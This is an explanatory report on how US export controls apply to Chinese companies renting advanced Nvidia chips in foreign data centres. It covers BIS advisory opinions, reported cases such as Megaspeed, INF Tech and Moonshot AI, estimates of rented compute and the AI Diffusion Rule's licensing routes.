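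The company told BIS that it could not apply this condition in a cloud, where software automatically assigns work to whichever machines are free. BIS agreed, so the condition did not apply where customers drew on many machines at once and nobody could tell who was using which. It still applied to a computer whose users the provider could identify, even if the provider used it to sell a service.

That reasoning fits large AI training jobs poorly. A customer who reserves 1,000 identical chips for a month is much easier to link to particular machines than one whose small jobs move around a shared pool. BIS had limited its opinion to the facts in the request, so it could have treated a customer with reserved chips differently. But the access condition applied only under one licence exception, and BIS would have needed a similar condition on AI chips to have anything to enforce.

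### The opinions of 2011 and 2014

Customers sometimes store controlled technology in the cloud, where a foreign network administrator working for the provider might see it. In January 2011 BIS said the provider did not need a deemed export licence for the administrator, because a provider that is not an exporter does not make a deemed export.

Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that this gets the rule backwards, because someone can make a deemed export without being an exporter in the ordinary sense. That is a good objection. The opinion also left unclear whether customers were liable for what the administrator saw.

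The third letter, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned programs that customers use online without downloading. BIS found that nobody exports the program, because the customer sends data to the server and gets processed data back, although someone might export technology in the process. Foreign government users could therefore use an American server to run certain encryption software that they might have needed a licence to download.

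According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the 2014 opinion let the online software industry grow quickly without treating each customer interaction as a possible export. The firm also stresses that all three letters depended on particular facts and mainly concerned providers. BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

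Companies nevertheless relied on the opinions as settled policy. When BIS was considering cloud controls in 2024, the trade groups National Foreign Trade Council and BSA | The Software Alliance argued that such controls would contradict the 2009 and 2011 opinions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024). BIS's *Advisory Opinions* web page still listed all three opinions in May 2026.

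In the Remote Access Rule that November, however, BIS said that one of its end-use controls had already covered some rentals where a restricted company was a data centre's main remote user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### The exclusion for encrypted data

The opinions had left cloud customers with a problem. An American engineering firm that backed up its email to a server in Germany might be exporting any controlled drawings in the attachments, even if nobody in Germany opened them.

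In June 2016 BIS excluded such transfers if they meet four conditions:

- the technology or software is unclassified;
- it stays encrypted from end to end, between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it;
- the encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective;
- nobody intentionally stores it in a Country Group D:5 country.

Data that only pass through such a country over the internet do not count as stored there. The sender and recipient can be the same person, so a firm's own backups are covered.

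Anyone who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that this will release controlled technology, now needs the same authorisation as someone handing over the technology itself. This makes sense for files, because nobody can learn anything from an encrypted drawing without the key.

The exclusion would usually not cover a training job on rented chips in a foreign data centre, though, because a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on them. The Shanghai company doesn't need the exclusion anyway, because its own data and program are not normally controlled. BIS had decided when a stored file counts as an export, which is a separate question from who may use the machine.

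### Why the deemed export rule did not help

The deemed export rule does not cover renting, because it depends on what a person learns. A Chinese engineer in California who logs in to a cluster of H100s learns how many chips are available, how much memory they have and what error messages they produce. Even a month of heavy use would not teach her the chip's circuit layout or how a factory makes it.

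A foreign visitor who uses a controlled microscope learns something about operating it, but BIS reads "use" technology so narrowly that even an ordinary operator's manual does not count, as Faegre Drinker's *Deemed Exports and Hiring of Foreign Nationals* notes. That reading made sense for a microscope, because the worry was that a visitor would learn to copy it, but a foreign developer mostly wants an AI chip in order to use it.

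### The one control that reached services

Section 744.6 of the EAR, on Americans' support for weapons programmes, did cover services. In 2009 it barred "any contract, service, or employment" that an American knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS told the cloud provider that this included computing services, even though the rest of the EAR did not cover them.

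A provider that knew a customer was designing a missile in one of the listed countries therefore needed a licence. It did not have to ask about nationality, because the rule depended on where the missile work took place. But a provider that could not see its customers' applications would seldom have had the knowledge the rule required.

BIS has since widened the section. As of August 2026, it covers nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for making certain chemical weapons ingredients, and military intelligence in countries including China and Russia, according to eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*. An American now needs a licence for a service that he knows "may assist or benefit" any of these, which is a much lower bar than direct assistance.

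The section also lets BIS inform Americans that an activity needs a licence because it could support one of these uses. In October 2022 BIS used this power on the chip industry. It informed all Americans at once, rather than writing to individual companies, and the requirement took effect on 12 October (Faegre Drinker, 2022). Americans then needed a licence for certain work that helped factories in China make advanced chips, even if the equipment was foreign and outside the EAR.

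BIS justified this by arguing that advanced computing and chipmaking equipment enabled China's military modernisation, including the development of weapons of mass destruction. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022) lists the restricted activities as shipping or transferring items, facilitating such shipments or transfers, and servicing the items. An American repairing a foreign machine in an advanced Chinese chip factory could therefore need a licence even if the factory made only phone chips. This greatly broadened the idea of weapons support and made section 744.6 a control on skilled labour in a commercial industry.

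BIS later narrowed the rule. The 2026 text exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of the employer. It also exempts clerical work such as arranging a shipment.

The 2022 extension did not cover renting out finished chips. The activities it listed involved equipment and materials for chip factories, so an American cloud company could still train a commercial model for a Chinese customer. The controls on weapons and military intelligence uses applied to that company only if it knew of such a use. But according to Baker McKenzie, BIS warned in 2025 that providing chips for AI training could trigger such controls. Section 744.6 did not apply to a Malaysian operator with no American staff.

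### What the tenant keeps

Rented computing power is in most respects easier to control than know-how. The Shanghai company's rental of 1,000 chips for 30 days comes to 720,000 chip-hours, which the data centre has to measure to bill the customer. No one could measure what Stemmler told the Iraqis in a comparable way. Latham & Watkins suggests that cloud companies screen users by location and internet address, manage their identities and keep audit logs. These records can show who logged in and how much computing power they used, but reveal much less about what they used it for.

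A provider can also end a rental early. If the data centre closes the account after 20 days, it withholds 240,000 chip-hours. But training programs routinely save copies of the unfinished model, and a customer who has downloaded the latest copy can continue on other chips. Closing the account may therefore only delay the customer until it finds another supplier. Cutting off Stemmler after his first delivery would likewise have denied Iraq his later advice but left it with the drawings.

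A customer that rents chips does not keep them, so it has to rent again to train its next model. In this respect, renting is more like buying enriched uranium than learning to enrich it, because a country with a working centrifuge design can build one plant after another. But unlike reactor fuel, a trained model is not used up, and the customer can copy it as often as it likes. Running the copies also takes chips, but these need not be the ones that trained the model.

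The customer's engineers also keep their experience. They have learned how to divide a job among 1,000 chips, recognise a training run that is going wrong and recover when machines fail. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and they can later use it on Chinese chips. The deemed export rule does not cover it, because they taught themselves. Even the older definition of release, which BIS dropped in 2016, covered only experience acquired in the United States, and these engineers acquired theirs in Shanghai.

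## How much controlled computing power do Chinese companies rent?

A real Chinese developer has done much the same thing as the hypothetical Shanghai company in Malaysia. In early March 2025 four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. Sending that much data over the internet could have taken months, so the engineers carried it to a data centre where their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. They later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

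The story comes from Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article that drew on people involved in the trips and on a company register. It does not name the developer, the data centre or the model. If each server held the usual eight chips, the company had rented about 2,400. If those were H100s, that would be roughly three times the Remote Access Rule's threshold.

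The developer first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. In late 2024, as Nvidia and its vendors began to audit users more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to rent through a Malaysian company instead. Both sides thought this might attract less scrutiny. The developer set up a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent, so the data centre's customer list would have shown a local firm.

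### Renting and smuggling

The developer was hiding its rental of computing power, though most of the industry considered such rentals lawful. Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in May that they were neither secret nor illegal under the law at the time.

Sanctions lists and end-use controls still applied, though. BIS later claimed that one of those controls had already covered some rentals, so the legality of a large cluster built for a single Chinese tenant was less certain than the industry assumed.

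Smuggling, which means moving the chips themselves into China without a licence, was always illegal under American law. In the largest case so far, the Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers use abroad.

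News reports often confuse renting chips abroad with importing them. In one case, 2,300 Nvidia chips went to Jakarta and a Chinese company used them remotely, but PC Gamer wrote that they "made their way to China via an Indonesian company".

### INF Tech and the large platforms

That company was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal traced its chips through each sale. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker whose parent is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on an American trade blacklist. Aivres then sold 32 of Nvidia's GB200 server racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304.

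INF Tech was not on the blacklist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. (Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100, and includes the B200 and B300.) According to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, the operator bought the chips only after it had found the Chinese customer, which is what American politicians objected to most. This suggests that the customer's demand caused the purchase, and that INF Tech was not just filling spare capacity.

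China's largest technology companies rented on a bigger scale. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200 chips through the Japanese cloud provider Datasection. Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the contract covered the equivalent of about 37,500 H100s, roughly 50 times the later threshold.

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly trained their Qwen and Doubao language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A data centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and a compliant structure, according to TechSpot. These reports name the models, which is unusual, but they do not give the number of chips or the share of the training done abroad.

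ByteDance also rented from American companies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview about the AI Diffusion Rule, the chip industry analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle and Google. Its cluster with Oracle in Johor, in southern Malaysia, may be among the largest offshore sites serving a Chinese company, but estimates of its size vary widely.

Some evidence about smaller and state-linked customers comes from tenders, which are public documents inviting bids. Some Chinese tenders name American cloud services. The Carnegie Endowment reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Unlike most evidence about rentals, a tender can identify the customer and what it wanted, but it does not prove that a provider accepted the order or that anyone used the chips.

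### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed faces suspicions of both kinds. It began as part of a Chinese gaming business and took its current name in March 2023. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to business filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026).

The New York Times reported that Megaspeed bought nearly $5 billion of Nvidia chips and other hardware over three years. Nearly $2 billion of the chips went into data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely, according to International Business Times Australia's *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia*. Renting out those chips would generally have been lawful.

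The suspicion that Megaspeed smuggled chips rests largely on a gap between its imports and Nvidia's count. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion or more, by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in a warehouse or at a site that the inspectors did not visit. Epoch AI includes the gap in its list of alleged diversions, but its model allows for the possibility that none of these chips reached China.

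Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out several on-site inspections and reviews and found no evidence of illicit transfers. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* notes that Megaspeed did not disclose how many chips it owns, what BIS examined or whether BIS identified any violations.

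The Malaysian government's position changed within a few days. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister said there was no investigation of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reported that on 13 November his ministry said it was investigating whether the chips had left the country, and that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared". Speedmatrix could import the chips without a permit, but since July 2025 anyone sending such chips out of Malaysia has needed one. On 18 November the minister said he had not yet received evidence that data centre tenants had re-exported chips in violation of American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

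Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed since 2025 for suspected breaches of local law. Authorities there suspect that servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere. American officials have been looking into the company since 2024, according to the New York Times. As of mid-November 2026 the allegations remained unproven and nobody had announced charges against Megaspeed, according to International Business Times Australia's *Megaspeed International*. (Singapore has charged five people and six companies over servers bought by another firm, Aperia, but that is a separate case.)

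The Megaspeed case became front-page news because of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of relationships with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, and with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Alice Huang, who is not related to him, was passing information to Beijing. The Chinese government denies this. Nvidia's board opened an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, according to The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*. Neither the resignation nor the inquiry has produced public evidence about where Megaspeed's chips are or who used them.

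### Moonshot AI

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, has been linked to at least four arrangements for Nvidia chips. According to NDTV Profit, the Trump administration alleged that the company was using the chips through data centres in East Asia. The allegation, as described, concerns renting chips rather than smuggling them.

CNBC reported that Moonshot had also held talks with at least one European data centre about leasing 8,000 or more processors. It wanted them mainly for inference (running finished models for users) but also asked about training. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* does not report a signed contract.

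In a third deal, Moonshot contracted to rent a cluster of B300s in Indonesia for $150 million but withdrew after the United States announced the Remote Access Rule, The Information reported on 19 November 2026. The cluster was due to start operating as early as 2027. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) adds that Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, compared with the typical 15 per cent or so. The report relied on two people with direct knowledge of the deal, and Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026) notes that Moonshot has not publicly confirmed it.

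The fourth case may not be an offshore rental. Documents filed with Beijing regulators show that in August 2026 Moonshot signed contracts to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300 chips, valued at 432 million yuan, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. The summary does not give the servers' location. If they are in China, somebody probably broke the ban on selling them there. The contracts value each server at about four and a half times the going rate in the United States. That fits a smuggled server better than one a Malaysian data centre could buy openly, but the price alone does not prove smuggling.

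### Estimates of the total

Deals with a published chip count probably make up only a small part of the computing power Chinese companies rent. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates the total AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second with an H100's.

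| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million | 16% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

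ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated the rented computing power with a Monte Carlo simulation. Using press reports and tender documents, he set a plausible range for each known site or group of sites, such as the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor. The simulation repeatedly picked a random value from each range and added the values up. The middle result is the central estimate, and the spread of results gives the range around it.

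The simulation also multiplies the known rentals by a factor to account for undiscovered ones. The analyst has to judge how large that factor should be, and the range depends heavily on that judgement. If the other three sources of computing power stay at their central values, rentals supply between 25 and 50 per cent of the total. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would account for less than 4 per cent of the central estimate for rentals.

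A companion article by ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. The match lends some support to the total, although the second analyst admits to a good deal of guesswork. It is little evidence of how much is rented, because the total could be the same if Zakaria had counted too many rented chips and too few smuggled ones.

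King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead looked for the lowest and highest possible figures. For the highest, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main American chip designers sold between 2022 and 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds left about 16 million. Excluding the capacity that leading American AI developers use left 11 million, and further sorting of the smaller buyers reduced this to about 9 million.

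The upper figure is the amount available to rent, so Chinese companies would reach it only if they rented all of it. The lower figure, 670,000, comes from reports of actual rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if those reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's central estimate is about 50 per cent higher than King's lower figure, but the two estimates are not fully independent because both analysts relied on public reports of Chinese rentals.

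King says that a million rented H100-equivalents would add at least 80 per cent to China's computing power. With ChinaTalk's figures the increase is only 56 per cent, because ChinaTalk estimates that China has more chips of its own. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, but it uses a different total, which excludes rentals. The same number of rented chips can therefore look much more or less important depending on what a writer counts as China's own supply.

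These estimates are mostly for around the end of 2025, and capacity has probably grown since then. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts. The providers could supply much better numbers, but none of the four largest American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power served Chinese firms.

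### Invoices and customs records

Nvidia's accounts do not make up for this missing information. The share of its revenue billed to customers with Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 per cent in the years after American chip controls began, according to a JPMorgan report cited by NDTV Profit, but Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025.

The billing address for a chip sale may be in a different country from the chips or the people using them. Megaspeed has its headquarters in Singapore, but many of the chips it bought went to Malaysia and Indonesia, and their users may have been in China. An American or European company can also buy chips through a Singapore office for a data centre elsewhere. The rise could reflect more renting by Chinese companies, more smuggling, or more data centres in the region, and the accounts do not separate these causes.

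Customs records track shipments rather than invoices, so they are better evidence of where chips go. In March and April 2025, Malaysia imported $3.4 billion worth of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan, more than in all of 2024. This is consistent with the reports of new data centres, but the records do not show where the chips went after import or who the data centres' tenants are.

Customs data are more useful for detecting smuggling than for detecting rentals, because nothing is shipped to China when a company rents computing power abroad. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

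Data centre leases are a closer measure of renting. Chinese cloud and platform companies account for about 30 per cent of demand from the largest cloud operators in East and Southeast Asia outside mainland China, according to McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover*. But this figure covers all kinds of data centres, including those full of ordinary servers for online shopping, and many of a Chinese cloud company's customers in Jakarta are presumably Indonesian.

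### Could they have done the same work in China?

How much Chinese developers gained from rented chips depends on what they could have done with the chips they had at home, so even a perfect count of rented chips would not measure the gain. Epoch AI studied 1,604 job advertisements from Chinese AI companies and concluded that these companies often use Chinese chips for inference but rarely for the initial training of large models. This suggests that foreign chips matter most for training, although job advertisements are indirect evidence.

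China also makes relatively few advanced chips. Hudson Institute reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Washington relaxed its rules to let Chinese companies import Nvidia's older H200, but Beijing blocked those imports to protect its own chipmakers. Chinese policy is therefore responsible for some of the demand for rented chips.

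The million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent are spread over many sites and tenants, so no single developer could use them all for one model. That is a better reason to doubt that the chips could be used for large-scale training than the one ChinaTalk gives, which is the delay in sending data over long distances. ChinaTalk's reason is weak because delay matters a great deal between chips working on the same job but much less between the chips and the customer, who can deliver the data before training starts, as the engineers with the hard drives did.

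Moonshot's willingness to pay half of a $150 million contract in advance suggests that it had no equally good option in China. Without the Indonesian chips, it could still have built a model by training more slowly, training something smaller or paying more for scarce chips at home. The Malaysian job needed perhaps 2,400 chips and may have been quite feasible in China, where companies had legally bought about 116,000 H800s before the United States banned them in October 2023. The H800 matches the H100 in raw speed but exchanges data more slowly. Tencent would have had more trouble finding the equivalent of 37,500 H100s at home, because many companies were competing for the same supply.

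## What would the AI Diffusion Rule have done about remote access, and why was it dropped?

American officials were trying to regulate rented computing several years before Chinese engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia, but their first concern was hackers. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump issued *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, which ordered action against foreign hackers who used American cloud services. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, O'Brien (2021) said that the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

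### Checking who the customer is

According to the law firm Steptoe, Executive Order 13984 required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and keep records on them, and to work with other agencies on restrictions for foreign countries and people that used American cloud services for cyberattacks.

AI became part of this policy in October 2023. When BIS tightened its chip controls that month, it also asked for comments on customers who rent computing power to develop large AI models. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It extended the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services and directed Commerce to require reports on foreign customers who train large models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Dept. of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS* (2024).

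In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run a customer identification programme and report any foreigners they knew to be training large AI models. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, the reporting requirement was aimed at models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could also have barred certain foreigners, or customers in certain countries, from American cloud services, according to National Law Review.

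Commerce put the proposal in its information technology security rules, not in the EAR, and the 2021 order relied on emergency powers. Commerce therefore did not have to argue that renting out a computer counts as an export.

The proposal would have covered some rentals by Chinese companies and missed others. Oracle is an American company, so it would have had to identify ByteDance as the customer for the cluster in Malaysia and report any large training run it knew about. A Malaysian company that owned its chips would not have had to do either unless it was reselling an American service. Even if Oracle had reported a training run, the run could have gone ahead unless Commerce used its power to bar the customer.

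Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* points out that the proposal created no immediate duties. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs, but Trump's own 2021 order still called for identity checks. Commerce seems not to have issued a final rule since.

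### Three groups of countries

A week before Biden left office, BIS tried a different approach. Instead of asking cloud companies about their customers, it limited how many advanced chips they could install outside the United States and its close partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send such chips to any country in the world. It then relaxed this requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries:

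- The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally still get chips without a licence.
- Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries. BIS left its strict rules for them unchanged.
- All other countries, from Poland and Israel to Malaysia and Indonesia. They faced new limits on quantity.

A company's headquarters mattered as well as its location. The Paris office of an Indian company could not use the exception for French companies.

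The rule gave each country in the large middle group an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation, and then refuse them. A government could get up to twice as much by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards the allocation.

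### Five ways to buy chips

The country allocation counted only chips that BIS licensed individually, so it was less restrictive than it looks. Large data centre companies could apply for a standing authorisation instead, and small buyers could use an exception. The table gives the limits in TPP and converts them into H100s at 15,832 TPP each.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
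|---|---|---|---|
| Partner exception | Companies based in the United States or a listed partner, for chips installed in those countries | None | No limit |
| Low-volume exception | Companies outside Macau and D:5 | 26.9 million TPP per company per year | 1,700 a year |
| Individual licence | Companies in the middle group | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 |
| National authorisation | Approved data centre companies from anywhere except Macau and D:5 | For each company in each country, 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
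| Universal authorisation | Approved data centre companies from the United States or a listed partner | At most 25% of the company's computing power outside the listed countries, and at most 7% in any one country there | Depends on the company's size |

Under the low-volume exception, BIS treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a company couldn't multiply its quota by setting up new firms. The exporter also had to notify BIS before sending a shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

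A company with a national authorisation could eventually install more than six times the country's entire allocation of chips, and several such companies could operate in the same country. BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the size of cluster it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. It was therefore willing to let an approved company in Malaysia own enough chips to train the previous year's best model, if the company accepted BIS's security conditions.

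The universal authorisation limited the share of its chips that a cloud company could put in different countries. An American company with a million H100s could put up to 250,000 of them outside the listed countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of those other countries, such as Malaysia. It would therefore need at least four countries to use the full 25 per cent. It also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

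If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both would have needed an authorisation. This mattered for rentals because data centres often involve several firms. A Chinese operator could not have got around the rule by having a local company own the chips.

### What a Chinese tenant would have noticed

The rule did not treat renting out a chip as an export. A Malaysian data centre that had bought 1,000 H100s under the low-volume exception could still have rented them to the Shanghai company. The rule would have affected the company mainly by making larger clusters harder to find and giving their owners more to lose if they upset BIS.

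INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Indonesia illustrate how the rule would have worked. If each counts as about 2.5 H100s, the purchase came to about 91 million TPP, more than three times the annual limit for a small buyer. So without a standing authorisation, the Indonesian telecoms company would have needed a licence, and the chips would have used up about 12 per cent of Indonesia's allocation. The application would also have let officials ask who the customer was before the chips left, though they might still have approved it.

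BIS did regulate rental directly in one place. A buyer using the partner exception had to certify that it would not, without BIS's permission, rent out the chips to companies located or headquartered outside the listed countries for training the most advanced closed models. BIS had to receive a copy of the certificate if the buyer had at least 253 million TPP of these chips (about 16,000 H100s).

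Tencent's later contract with the Japanese company Datasection shows how this would have worked. If Datasection had bought the 15,000 chips for a site in Japan under this exception, it could have rented them to Tencent for most purposes. It would have needed permission only if Tencent wanted to train a closed model above the rule's computing threshold.

### The control on closed weights

That threshold came from 4E091, a new technology entry on the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS chose that number because weights from smaller training runs were already stored around the world. Its experts also expected models above that threshold to make dangerous activities considerably easier.

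The Shanghai company's rental would have come nowhere near the threshold. Chips seldom reach their peak speed in training, so suppose each H100 manages 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit rate, or about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Over 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds:

1,000 chips × 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 1 per cent of the threshold. Tencent rented the equivalent of 37,500 H100s, which on the same assumption would reach the threshold in about 11 weeks.

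The threshold could also rise as published models improved. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, since anyone could download the published one instead. It also exempted published weights, regardless of the size of the training run, and published weights that a developer had trained further, up to 25 per cent of the training or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher. These exemptions would have helped Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot, which publish the weights of many of their models.

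For weights still under control, BIS planned to refuse most licence applications from companies headquartered outside the listed countries, because it reasoned that one theft would spread a model permanently. The control also applied to weights that companies produced abroad on controlled American chips. But permanent staff of companies headquartered in listed countries could have worked with the weights whatever their nationality, so a Chinese researcher at an American AI developer would not have needed a deemed export licence.

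The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry for cloud companies to its list of "red flags", the facts that should make an exporter ask questions. It applied when a provider was helping to train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer headquartered outside the listed countries. BIS gave the example of an American provider training a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company. The subsidiary might then send the weights to its parent. The provider had to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, it had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one, or risk liability for helping with a violation.

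Unlike BIS's 2009 opinion, the new warning made the location of a customer's headquarters matter, but only for the largest training runs and only because the resulting model weights might be exported. A customer could have trained a model without exporting anything by leaving the weights on the provider's servers in the United States. BIS also imposed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another.

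### The case for the rule

BIS argued that controls aimed at particular countries were too easy to get around. It cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where chips were going, who would use them and for what.

For rentals, limiting the supply of chips has a clear advantage over identity checks because it works even if the provider does not know its real customer. A check might have identified only the Malaysian company set up by the developer with the hard drives, but a limit on the data centre's chips would have applied regardless of who rented them.

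BIS also wanted to slow the spread of the most powerful models without cutting other countries off from AI. It argued that a delay between the first advanced models and their wider spread would give researchers time to understand the risks and develop protections. It did not restrict published models, partly because small firms and safety researchers relied on them.

### The objections

A limit on supply affects every customer, including those who pose no risk. A Polish hospital and a Chinese AI company renting chips in Warsaw would have drawn on the same Polish allocation. BIS accepted this drawback because it could not reliably tell customers apart from a distance, but the Polish government had good reason to be annoyed.

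The list of partners made this worse in Europe because it included ten members of the European Union and left out the other 17, although the EU is a single market and a company in Warsaw can normally buy from one in Berlin without restrictions. The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the rule, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

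Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness. Oracle warned that it would give much of the world market to Chinese suppliers. Both companies stood to lose sales, and Oracle also had a large cluster in Malaysia at stake. The warning about Chinese competition was plausible in the long run but weak for the period the rule covered, since Huawei could make only a small fraction of the advanced chips that American designers sold.

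Companies also complained about the burden of complying. BIS estimated that the rule would lead to about 800 additional submissions, which is not many for a worldwide licensing system. But the estimate covered paperwork and left out the cost of delayed projects, security improvements and lost customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule without first publishing a proposal, as the Export Control Reform Act allows, and took comments only afterwards. The comment period ended on 15 May 2025, the same day companies had to start complying with most of the rule. The docket listed 67 comments at that point, according to BIS.

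BIS, now under Trump's appointees, agreed with the critics and said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. These objections apply to the country limits and the licensing system, but they are much weaker reasons for dropping the condition on renting chips for the largest training runs. That condition applied to few customers and could have been kept without the rest of the rule.

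### The announcement of May 2025

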